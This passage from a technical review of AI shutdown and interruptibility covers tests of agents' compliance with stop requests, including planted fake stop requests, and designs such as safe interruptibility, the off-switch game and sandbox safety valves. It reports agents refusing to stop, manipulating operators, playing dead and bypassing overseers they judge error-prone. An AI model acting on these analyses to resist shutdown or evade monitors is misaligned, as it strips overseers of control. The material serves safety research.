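Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test and attributed its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. This is evidence against a drive for self-preservation in that model, but it fits the incentive formula, which requires only that finishing be worth more to the agent than being stopped. If the stop fails, a confused agent can do as much damage as a defiant one, although confusion is much easier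 to fix, through clearer instructions.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more varied conditions. The study inserted stop requests into records of agents' work and observed how seven models responded. The records came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from the SWE-chat collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 3.6% of requests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% in the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

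Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without any means of verification. In a further test, they planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its work, where obeying was the mistake. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, with verification | Genuine requests not obeyed, without verification | Planted requests obeyed, without verification |
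|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without verification, a model that obeys real requests may obey requests from anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few real requests but obeyed most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 did nearly the reverse. A low rate of non-compliance is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the test also counts false stops. The signature check may not account for all of the improvement, because the version with verification also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check.

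On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. Models sometimes said that the task came first or was nearly finished, though these may not have been the real reasons. Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. Without verification, a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, followed by an order to stop, produced the most non-compliance on both benchmarks, reaching 31% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Saying that the task was cancelled produced the least non-compliance in the main tests, so a firm that stops its agent at a spending limit might do better to use that wording.

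Agents may also fail to notice a request. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt requests to agents partway through a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of 40 runs. They acknowledged every request that arrived as a message but none that appeared in a tool's output, and carried on in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same task. The samples are small and the models are old, but the comparison with enforcement is still useful. When the harness ended the run on detecting the request, all 120 runs across six models stopped, compared with 23% when the same task relied on the agent's cooperation.

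### What compliance tests leave out

Rates from different tests may not measure the same thing. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) placed 21 models in everyday workplace scenarios with no malicious instructions. Agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time in scenarios designed around resisting shutdown or restrictions, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios. The 15.8% rate is far below the 88% to 95% in Schlatter and colleagues' harshest results, but it counts actions such as deception or disclosing private data, not refusals to stop. An agent that leaked a file and then shut down when told to would still be counted. A language model generated the scenarios and GPT-4o judged the outcomes, although human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on risky actions in 95% of a sample of 60.

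A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for records of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore more informative about ordinary work, but they cover only programming and six wordings of the request.

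Four of the seven models complied with every SWE-chat request in 3,000 trials each, but if the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. The trials came from only 50 sessions, so they may not be independent, and the rate could be higher. The test also recorded only the model's reply, not whether a running process had ended.

Gunter and colleagues examine mathematically whether good behaviour in a test carries over to a slightly different setting. For agents that choose nearly the best available actions, they prove that a small enough change in the setting delays shutdown by less than one step on average. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but from which they can resume acting. If agents can do this, even a tiny change can remove the guarantee. An overseer therefore has to confirm that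 an agent that looks inactive cannot resume acting.

The largest gap in the tests is that they don't cover what an agent does before the stop request. ShutdownMod sends every request regardless of the agent's behavior, so it tests only Carey and Everitt's later decision, the one made after the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. The tests also give agents ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has acquired a harmful goal in training and has more to lose from being stopped.

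## Agents designed to be neutral about being stopped

An agent has no incentive to influence its trigger if it values being stopped exactly as much as finishing its task. Researchers have proposed several designs that aim for this balance or give the agent some other reason to accept a stop. Most come with a proof, but the proofs make different assumptions about the trigger. If only one in 106 of a firm's alarms is correct, the firm needs a design that still works when the trigger is wrong.

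### Learning as if no interruption will come again

An agent that learns from reward can learn to avoid stops even if nobody intended it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5. The robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

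Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as part of the task it is learning. Their scheme has three parts:

- **An initiation function, I,** looks at everything that has happened so far and gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt. It does the work of a trigger's signal and threshold.
- **An interruption policy** determines what the agent does during an interruption, such as backing away from a cliff edge or standing still.
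- **A limit, θₜ,** caps the probability that the interruption policy takes over at step t.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ × I, and its own policy otherwise. The limit θₜ must start below 1, because an agent that always stops in a certain situation never learns what comes after it, and then rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θₜ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still carry on through about 7% of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that share, but a firm would still need a separate emergency stop.

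An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is some such schedule of interruptions under which its policy approaches the best policy for an agent that nobody interrupts. However often it has been stopped, it eventually acts as if it will never be stopped again. Yudkowsky (2017) writes more simply in *Interruptibility* that the agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions".

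Some common learning methods already meet this definition. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of what comes next, where γ is the discount and s′ is the new situation:

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × (the highest value of any action in s′).
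- Sarsa's target is r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′).

Suppose the best action in state s′ is worth 10, halting there is worth 0, and the agent has to halt half the time. Q-learning uses 10 in its target every time, so the halts don't affect the value it learns. Sarsa uses 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it learns that s′ is worth about 5 and may start to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa update its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced a different action.

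The fix works only if the halt replaces the agent's action. If a person picks up the robot, its action leads to a different state, and even Q-learning will learn from that. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models, can easily be made safe in this way. For systems with several agents, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each agent its own interruption scheme and warns that interruptions may change the joint policy learned by a server that controls them all.

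The definition covers every initiation function, so the guarantee holds even if the trigger is useless. If the firm halted its invoice agent whenever an invoice number ended in 7, a safely interruptible agent would not learn to avoid those invoices. It also would not learn from justified stops. Orseau and Armstrong assume the designer has already chosen the right reward. If the agent earns a point for every invoice it pays, including forged ones, it will keep trying to pay forged invoices however often the harness halts it.

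Neutrality also reduces an agent's reward when stops are frequent. A safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and averages 0.5 points, although it could earn 0.6 by staying in. A neutral agent also has no reason to prepare for a stop that it could predict. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an interruption every night at 2 a.m. and suggest that this case may need a completely different solution. An invoice agent that acted as if no stop were coming might begin a long batch at 1:59 and leave the accounts in disorder.

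### Compensating the agent for a stop

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Nate Soares and colleagues developed in 2015, pays the agent exactly what it loses by stopping. Carey and Everitt analyse it in *Human Control*. The agent has a normal reward, Rᴺ, for its task and another, Rˢ, for shutting down properly. When it receives a stop request, it also gets a compensating term:

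f = (expected Rᴺ if no stop comes) − (expected Rˢ if a stop comes).

Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 points by finishing and none by stopping. The term adds 10 points if it stops, so the agent gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. Unlike a fixed reward, the term changes with the points the agent expects from finishing. If the remaining invoices are worth only 7 points, the term adds 7.

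The weakness of this design is that the agent has no reason to keep the pause function working, because until a pause request arrives, it plans as though none will. Suppose the pause function breaks and repairing it would take the agent 0.1 points of effort. The agent gains nothing from a working pause, so the repair is a pure loss. For the same reason, the agent might let a second agent that nobody can pause handle its payments, if doing so saved a little time.

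*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes part of this. The agent plans both for receiving a stop request and for not receiving one, and ignores any effect it could have on which happens. Because it always gives weight to the possibility of a request, it keeps itself able to stop and avoids creating helpers that cannot.

Neither kind of agent has a reason to keep its overseer properly informed. *Human Control* gives an example in which manipulating the user earns the agent a little extra reward but sometimes prevents a user who wants a shutdown from asking for one. Both kinds of agent manipulate the user and then obey whatever request they receive. On average, the user ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down.

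An indifferent agent will tolerate a trigger that fires far too often, but it will not help to improve it. If an unusual invoice is likely to cause a false stop, the agent could prevent the stop by attaching the supplier's confirmation, but it would not do so because the effort would bring it no reward. If the trigger misses real frauds, the agent has no reason to report that either.

### Treating a stop as evidence

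*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that accepts being stopped because it may learn something from the stop. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can immediately take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, because the person removes only bad outcomes. Suppose a payment is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise:

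- Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the person stops every bad payment.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the payment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This is more than 8.5 only if **e is below about 9.5%**. Above that, the agent does better by bypassing the person, even though it shares the person's aims. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool, and argue that such a car should not offer the child a way to turn it off.

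The two kinds of error do not matter equally. If the overseer stops a share f of good payments and misses a share m of bad ones, the agent waits only when

**9.5f + m < 1.**

In this example, false stops weaken the agent's reason to accept oversight far more than missed stops do. The agent won't defer to an overseer who stops 12% of good payments, even if no bad payment gets through, but it will defer to one who misses 90% of the bad payments and never stops a good one.

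The same reasoning applies to an automatic trigger such as the invoice firm's detector. The detector saves more than it costs, so an agent that shared the firm's costs would accept it. If a better model made harmful payments so rare that obeying the detector lost money, the agent would do better to bypass it. The firm should reach the same conclusion, but it might not want the agent to act on that conclusion before the firm does.

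The agent's conclusion also depends on its own estimates. Suppose it believes that only 1% of its payments are bad, when the true figure is 5%. It will then bypass any overseer who errs more than about 2% of the time. At the true rate, however, waiting for an overseer who errs 5% of the time would be worth about 9.0, and acting without waiting only 8.5. If the agent is certain what the person wants, any chance of overseer error is enough to make it stop deferring.

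Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × A − |μ| × P.

Here A is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and P is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. If the person's decisions are unrelated to U, then A is zero and waiting never helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being stopped by such a person to being struck by lightning. A trigger that fires on invoice numbers ending in 7 is just as random, so the agent has no reason to accept it. This kind of agent therefore respects a trigger only if the trigger tracks the need to stop.

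A designer could try to make the agent more deferential by making it less certain. But the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and an agent that is too unsure cannot choose sensible actions to propose. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model makes the person the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

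### Overseers who err or see less than the agent

Later work has examined how far the result depends on a good overseer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the overseer is rational with some probability and otherwise always chooses the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticise this model of irrationality as unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They model an overseer who generally chooses well but makes random errors, and prove that an agent certain of the overseer's values will always evade supervision. If the agent is uncertain, whether it defers depends on the case.

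Benavoli and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational overseer can look unreliable. Suppose the finance manager cares about both paying suppliers promptly and avoiding fraud, but has no fixed way to weigh them against each other. If she has to choose between a fast process and a safe one, her choice may vary from day to day. An agent that learns from her choices will treat the inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say they cannot rank the options. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, so this problem could arise in practice.

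An overseer may also have too little information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or modern type. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

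| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best response is to let the code run on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the agent bypass the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two have the same goal.

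Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer if the person's information makes its own redundant, and never needs to defer if its information makes the person's redundant. Between these cases, giving the person more information, giving the agent less, or allowing limited communication between them can sometimes make the agent defer less often. A firm therefore cannot assume that a slightly better dashboard for its manager will make the agent defer to her more often. But if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the manager can safely make every decision. This assumes that asking her has no drawbacks, which would be false if she had hundreds of invoices to review.

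### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. It obeys every stop request (*obedience*), it ensures that its overseer asks for a stop whenever the evidence calls for one (*vigilance*), and stopping does no harm on average, measured from a neutral level of 0 (*caution*).

Carey and Everitt prove that any such agent is beneficial on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant overseer asks for a stop and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than 0.

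Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If a firm could no longer pay anyone without its invoice agent, even a vigilant manager might have to leave that agent running when it was causing harm.

The guarantee holds for any number of false stops, but the proof sets no limit on the harm once an overseer can fail to act on the evidence. Suppose the agent earns the firm $100 on 90% of days and loses it $500 on the other 10%. If a manager stops it only on bad days, the firm gains an average of $90 a day. If she also stops it on half of the good days, the average falls to $45 but remains positive. If she instead lets it run on every good day but ignores clear warnings on half of the bad days, the average is $65. That average would be −$160 if the firm lost $5,000 on each bad day.

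A trigger can be vigilant even if its signal is imperfect, because vigilance depends on what the overseer knows. The invoice detector misses 5% of frauds, but an unflagged payment has only about a 0.0005% chance of being fraudulent, far below the 0.25% threshold. Given the evidence, the firm is right to let unflagged payments through and to stop at each alarm. Its trigger is therefore vigilant despite its errors, as long as the firm has estimated the rates and costs correctly.

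An agent can also shut down at the right times without being under anyone's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If it knows what the user really wants, it still ends the conversation when it should. But it fails a user who wants it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent's obedience and its user's vigilance protect the user if the user's values change in this way, provided that the change does not make the user less vigilant.

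Carey and Everitt propose choosing the most rewarding policy that meets all three conditions, but accept that this is hard to apply directly. Checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing what people value, and a designer who knew that exactly could simply build an agent to pursue it. Designers would therefore have to approximate the conditions, for example by training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans and to prefer actions that people can reverse. The proof requires vigilance every time, and nobody has established that such methods ensure it.

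### No preference about when to stop

Thornley proposes avoiding the theorems by giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer one run to another only if both lasted the same time, so it would have no preference between stopping now and stopping later.

As Thorstad reports, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. Cullen and colleagues measure *neutrality* by how evenly an agent's choices are spread over the possible lengths:

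Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the run has length l. An agent that chooses between two lengths at random scores 1, while one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. They also measure *usefulness*, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

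Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still lose a lot. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages about 50 coins, although it could collect 100 by always pressing the button. It still gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects everything available in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

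The agent's neutrality does not depend on how well the trigger works, because the agent has no preference about how long a run lasts. But Thorstad also questions whether an agent should always avoid causing a shutdown. If its actions were about to lead to a catastrophe, it would be better for the agent to encourage a shutdown. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one may have no reason to raise the alarm when its trigger misses a problem.

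### Absolute priority for stop commands

Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent should put obeying stop commands ahead of everything else. They show why a bonus for obedience is not enough. If an agent gets 1,000 points for obeying and 10 for each invoice it pays, it gains more by ignoring the command when 101 invoices are left. A larger bonus only raises the number of invoices needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus fails too, because every obedient action would have the same infinite value, so the agent could not tell good work from bad.

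Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the command, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. This means no number of invoices can outweigh a command to stop.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking in, because an agent may not learn it correctly from examples. If the examples do not record whether the person had asked the agent to stop, it will learn whichever preference is more common. Most examples of ordinary work would teach it that staying on is better, so it would try to keep people from stopping it.

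The proposal has difficulty with both false alarms and missed dangers. Benavoli and colleagues assume that people may misjudge tasks but make no mistakes about the stop command, because the command is simple. A false alarm violates that assumption, and the agent will obey it even if wages go unpaid. The agent also has to be sure that a command is genuine. One of the requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests begins "Stop now, please", which anyone could write in an invoice. If the trigger misses a real danger, the ranking prevents the agent from shutting itself down, because staying on then has absolute priority too.

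Benavoli and colleagues accept that strict priorities can be impractical when consequences are uncertain. An absolute rule against killing might keep a robot from ever driving, since any journey carries some risk of death. They argue that stop commands avoid most of this problem if the surrounding system can cope with a stop, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot.

### An agent whose main goal is to be switched off

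An agent that values being stopped more than finishing its task will try to set off its own trigger. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes using this incentive to detect dangerous abilities. The agent's main goal is to be shut down, and its second goal is to do useful work. Shutdown is deliberately difficult to achieve, so an agent without dangerous abilities soon does best by giving up on trying to be shut down and working instead.

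The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, but the inner one is weak enough that any agent with a dangerous ability could get out. A shutdown button lies between them. For example, the developer could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit the page to switch itself off. Similarly, an agent that was becoming able to manipulate its users could unlock the button by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking.

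Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody will ever create a dangerous agent if four assumptions hold for every dangerous level of ability:

1. There is a lower level at which an agent can already escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent between those two levels before they try anything more capable.
3. That agent escapes immediately and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop building more capable agents.

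Each assumption could easily fail. Developers may not think of every dangerous ability, or one model may be far more capable than the last. An agent that can reach the button may delay pressing it, perhaps because it learned in training to finish every task first. After a shutdown, developers may strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer also warns that people could come to depend on an agent that works for years and then finds a way to switch itself off. Developers should therefore choose tests that an agent either passes at once or never passes.

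A well-chosen trigger matters more for this design than for any of the others. If the inner sandbox is too weak, the agent switches itself off and does no work, but if it is too strong, a dangerous agent remains inside with a reason to look for another way to be shut down. The trigger must respond to something the agent can do harmlessly, such as visiting a web page. The firm could not safely combine this design with its daily limit of $50,000, because the agent could get itself stopped by sending out more than that.

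### Which designs tolerate a faulty trigger

| Design | If the trigger fires too often | If the trigger misses harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | The agent does not learn to avoid it, but work is lost | The agent keeps following its reward |
| Utility indifference | The agent accepts the stops and does nothing to reduce them | The agent has no reason to report or repair the fault |
| Off-switch game | The agent may bypass the trigger | The agent usually still accepts the trigger |
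| Shutdown instructability | The guarantee holds, but the agent is less useful | The guarantee fails if the evidence called for a stop |
| Incomplete preferences | The agent has no reason to resist | The agent may have no reason to raise the alarm |
| Absolute priority | The agent obeys every stop, however costly | The agent may not shut itself down |
| Conitzer's safety valve | The agent switches itself off and does no work | A dangerous agent keeps looking for a way to be shut down |

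Safe interruptibility, utility indifference and incomplete preferences tolerate a faulty trigger best, in the sense that its errors give the agent no new reason to resist. Absolute priority also prevents resistance, but assumes that every stop command is correct. Shutdown instructability tolerates a trigger that is too sensitive, but not one that does not respond to the evidence. The off-switch game requires a trigger accurate enough that the agent judges it worth obeying, and Conitzer's proposal requires one that responds to every dangerous ability in time.

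An agent that is neutral about being stopped tolerates a faulty trigger but has no reason to help improve it. An agent in the off-switch game does have a reason to tell its overseer about a suspicious invoice, because it gains when the overseer decides well. But for the same reason, it can overrule an overseer it considers unreliable. Shutdown instructability avoids this conflict by requiring the agent both to keep its overseer vigilant and to obey, although nobody yet knows how to train an agent that reliably does both.

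## Principles for building and maintaining triggers

In May 2026, Singapore brought together AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and includes ten principles for managing AI agents. One of them is interruptibility. It holds that people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Three parties share the work:

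- **Developers** build the means of stopping outside the agent's reasoning, let people redirect an agent without ending the whole task, and provide graded responses.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that use the agent, choose thresholds in proportion to the seriousness of the problem.
- **Whoever controls the execution environment**, meaning the systems in which the agent runs and acts, undoes its effects where necessary. This may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

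The invoice firm would therefore set the threshold for a stop that its vendor builds. The right threshold depends on costs that only the firm knows, but the firm needs the vendor's help to set it well, because the vendor can better measure the error rates needed to judge an alarm. The duty to reverse effects is harder to meet, because the firm can't undo a payment without the supplier's cooperation.

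The principle also leaves open what evidence should cause a stop and who should act on it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to what went wrong. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

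| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. In the other cases, companies withdrew their systems, regulators or courts ordered a halt, or platforms cut off access.

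Better triggers would have helped most in the 340 incidents where somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, but would have done little in the 506 where nobody had the authority to stop it. One example of the latter is COMPAS, a program American courts used for years to score defendants' risk of reoffending, despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias.

For agents, missing technology was the more common problem, accounting for 30 of the 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. But Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents, and only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents. Six incidents are too few to support a conclusion about programs that pay invoices or write code.

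Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding without seeing each other's answers. For 80% of the retained incidents, they agreed on what had stopped the system. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible for only 60%, and these feasibility judgements scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed beforehand. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding in five.

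The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain result. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and one coding rule treated deepfakes and similar content as gaps in the law, although reliable screening for them isn't technically feasible either. The 80% figure is more certain, but it covers only reported harms. Cases where someone stops a system before it hurts anybody will rarely reach the database, so 80% is not the chance that a harmful system will go unstopped.

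### Keep the stop outside the agent's reasoning

If a stop depends on the agent's cooperation, the agent may refuse, misunderstand the request or fail to notice it. In Munirathinam's comparison, halts by the harness were far more reliable than requests to the agent, which is good evidence for putting the stop in the harness or outside it.

The drawback is that the harness may be unable to detect what the agent is in the middle of doing. Machinery standards address a similar problem with two kinds of stop. Perez describes one that cuts the power immediately and another that brings the machine to a controlled halt first. The invoice firm could copy the second by having the harness block the payment tool at once, give the agent two minutes to record payments already sent, and then end the run whether or not the agent had finished. This would let a cooperative agent leave better records, while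 limiting an uncooperative one to two extra minutes in which it could not pay anyone.

An agent may be able to disable a stop that runs outside it. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that could edit the harness's files or use its passwords might disable a stop in the same way. The firm should therefore run the stop from an account that the agent cannot use, although the firm then has another system to maintain. Even then, the agent may be able to keep the trigger from firing by influencing the signal that the trigger monitors.

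### Combine signals that fail in different ways

Process plants rely on several protective layers. If an operator doesn't respond to an alarm, an automatic system should shut the process down, and if that fails, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage. The invoice firm's layers might be the manager's response to an alert, the harness's block on the payment tool and a limit that the bank enforces. If each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail at once one time in 1,000.

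Engineers can also combine several sensors within one layer by voting. Under one-of-two voting, the system stops if either of two sensors fires. Under two-of-three voting, it stops if at least two of three sensors fire. Let m be the chance that a sensor misses a real danger and f the chance that it fires when nothing is wrong. If the sensors' errors are independent, the error rates are:

- **One of two:** missed stops m²; false stops 1 − (1 − f)².
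- **Two of three:** missed stops 3m² − 2m³; false stops 3f² − 2f³.

Suppose the invoice firm uses copies of its earlier detector, which misses 5% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. The agent again takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are fraudulent. A missed stop costs $20,000 and a false stop costs $50.

| Arrangement | Frauds missed | Genuine payments stopped | Expected cost of errors |
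|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 1% | $60,000 |
| One of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | $100,000 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | $2,900 |

Under one-of-two voting, the second detector makes the firm worse off because it nearly doubles false stops to prevent losses that were already fairly small. Two-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error. One-of-two voting becomes the cheaper of the two arrangements only if a missed fraud costs more than about $2 million. A designer should choose a voting rule by comparing the costs of the two errors rather than assume that the most sensitive arrangement is the safest.

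Two-of-three voting also works better when a detector breaks. If one detector is stuck on, the agent keeps running until either of the others fires, whereas one-of-two voting would halt it permanently.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Suppose each detector misses 5% of forgeries, including 2% that fool every detector because they all read the same scanned invoice. Two-of-three voting then misses about 2.3% of forgeries, and one-of-two voting misses about 2.1%. Adding detectors that read the same scan can't bring either figure below 2%.

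Detectors built on different language models may also share blind spots. The two models that coded Perez's incidents came from rival companies and still made some of the same mistakes. The firm would do better to combine different sources of information, such as a classifier that reads the invoice, a check against bank details confirmed by phone, and a running total for each supplier.

Such varied signals are harder to combine by voting because some are more informative than others. If the bank details differ from those the supplier confirmed yesterday, that alone may justify stopping the payment, but two-of-three voting would let it through if the other two signals looked normal. The firm could stop a payment whenever the bank details don't match, and require weaker signals to agree before they stop one.

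### Move to a safe state when the signal is lost

If the harness acts only when it receives an alarm, it will carry on as if nothing were wrong when the monitor breaks. Process plants can avoid this problem by arranging the controls so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards its safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, though the technical standard does not require it. The invoice firm could have its monitor send a message every ten seconds and have the harness hold all payments if the messages stop.

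Whether the firm should do this depends on the cost of holding payments. Normally, 0.01% of the agent's actions are fraudulent, well below the 0.25% threshold for a $50 stop, so losing the monitor wouldn't justify a full stop. But if holding a payment until the monitor restarts costs only $1, the threshold falls to 1/20,001, or 0.005%, and a short hold is worthwhile.

The calculation changes if someone may have caused the outage. If a fraudster causes one outage in a hundred and forges half the payments during it, a payment made during any given outage has about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, which would justify a full stop.

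A fail-safe default also lets an attacker halt the agent by crashing its monitor. And it assumes that stopping is safe, which was not true of the locomotive at Lac-Mégantic. An agent that keeps a warehouse cold, for example, might need to hand over control to a simple thermostat when its monitor fails.

### Add random checks

Random checks are a fairer alternative to undisclosed thresholds, and they can also find problems that don't affect the trigger's signal and discourage an agent from hiding misconduct. In the earlier example of an agent that might skip a check on new bank details, the trigger caught 10% of hidden cases, and honesty became the better choice only if more than about 21% were caught. Suppose the firm also inspects a random share r of runs, and an inspection always exposes a skipped check in time to stop the run. The share of hidden cases caught is then 0.1 + 0.9r, which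 exceeds 21% when r is above about 12%.

If the agent makes 2,000 runs a month and each inspection takes ten minutes, this requires about 40 hours of work. If inspections expose only half of the skipped checks, the firm needs twice as many inspections. Improving the detector may be a better use of its money, especially if fraud is so rare that inspectors almost never find any. Random checks influence an agent only if it encountered them in training or takes them into account when it plans.

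### Keep the signal out of training

Rewarding an agent for not setting off its trigger can teach it to conceal harm, so a developer may prefer to use the signal only for oversight. OpenAI uses one proxy, the user's mood, in this way and does not treat it as a goal or optimisation target. Its analyses look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and AI judges then examine them for misbehaviour that might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

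A signal this weak is useful for deciding which conversations to read, but a trigger based on it would probably stop a great many harmless ones.

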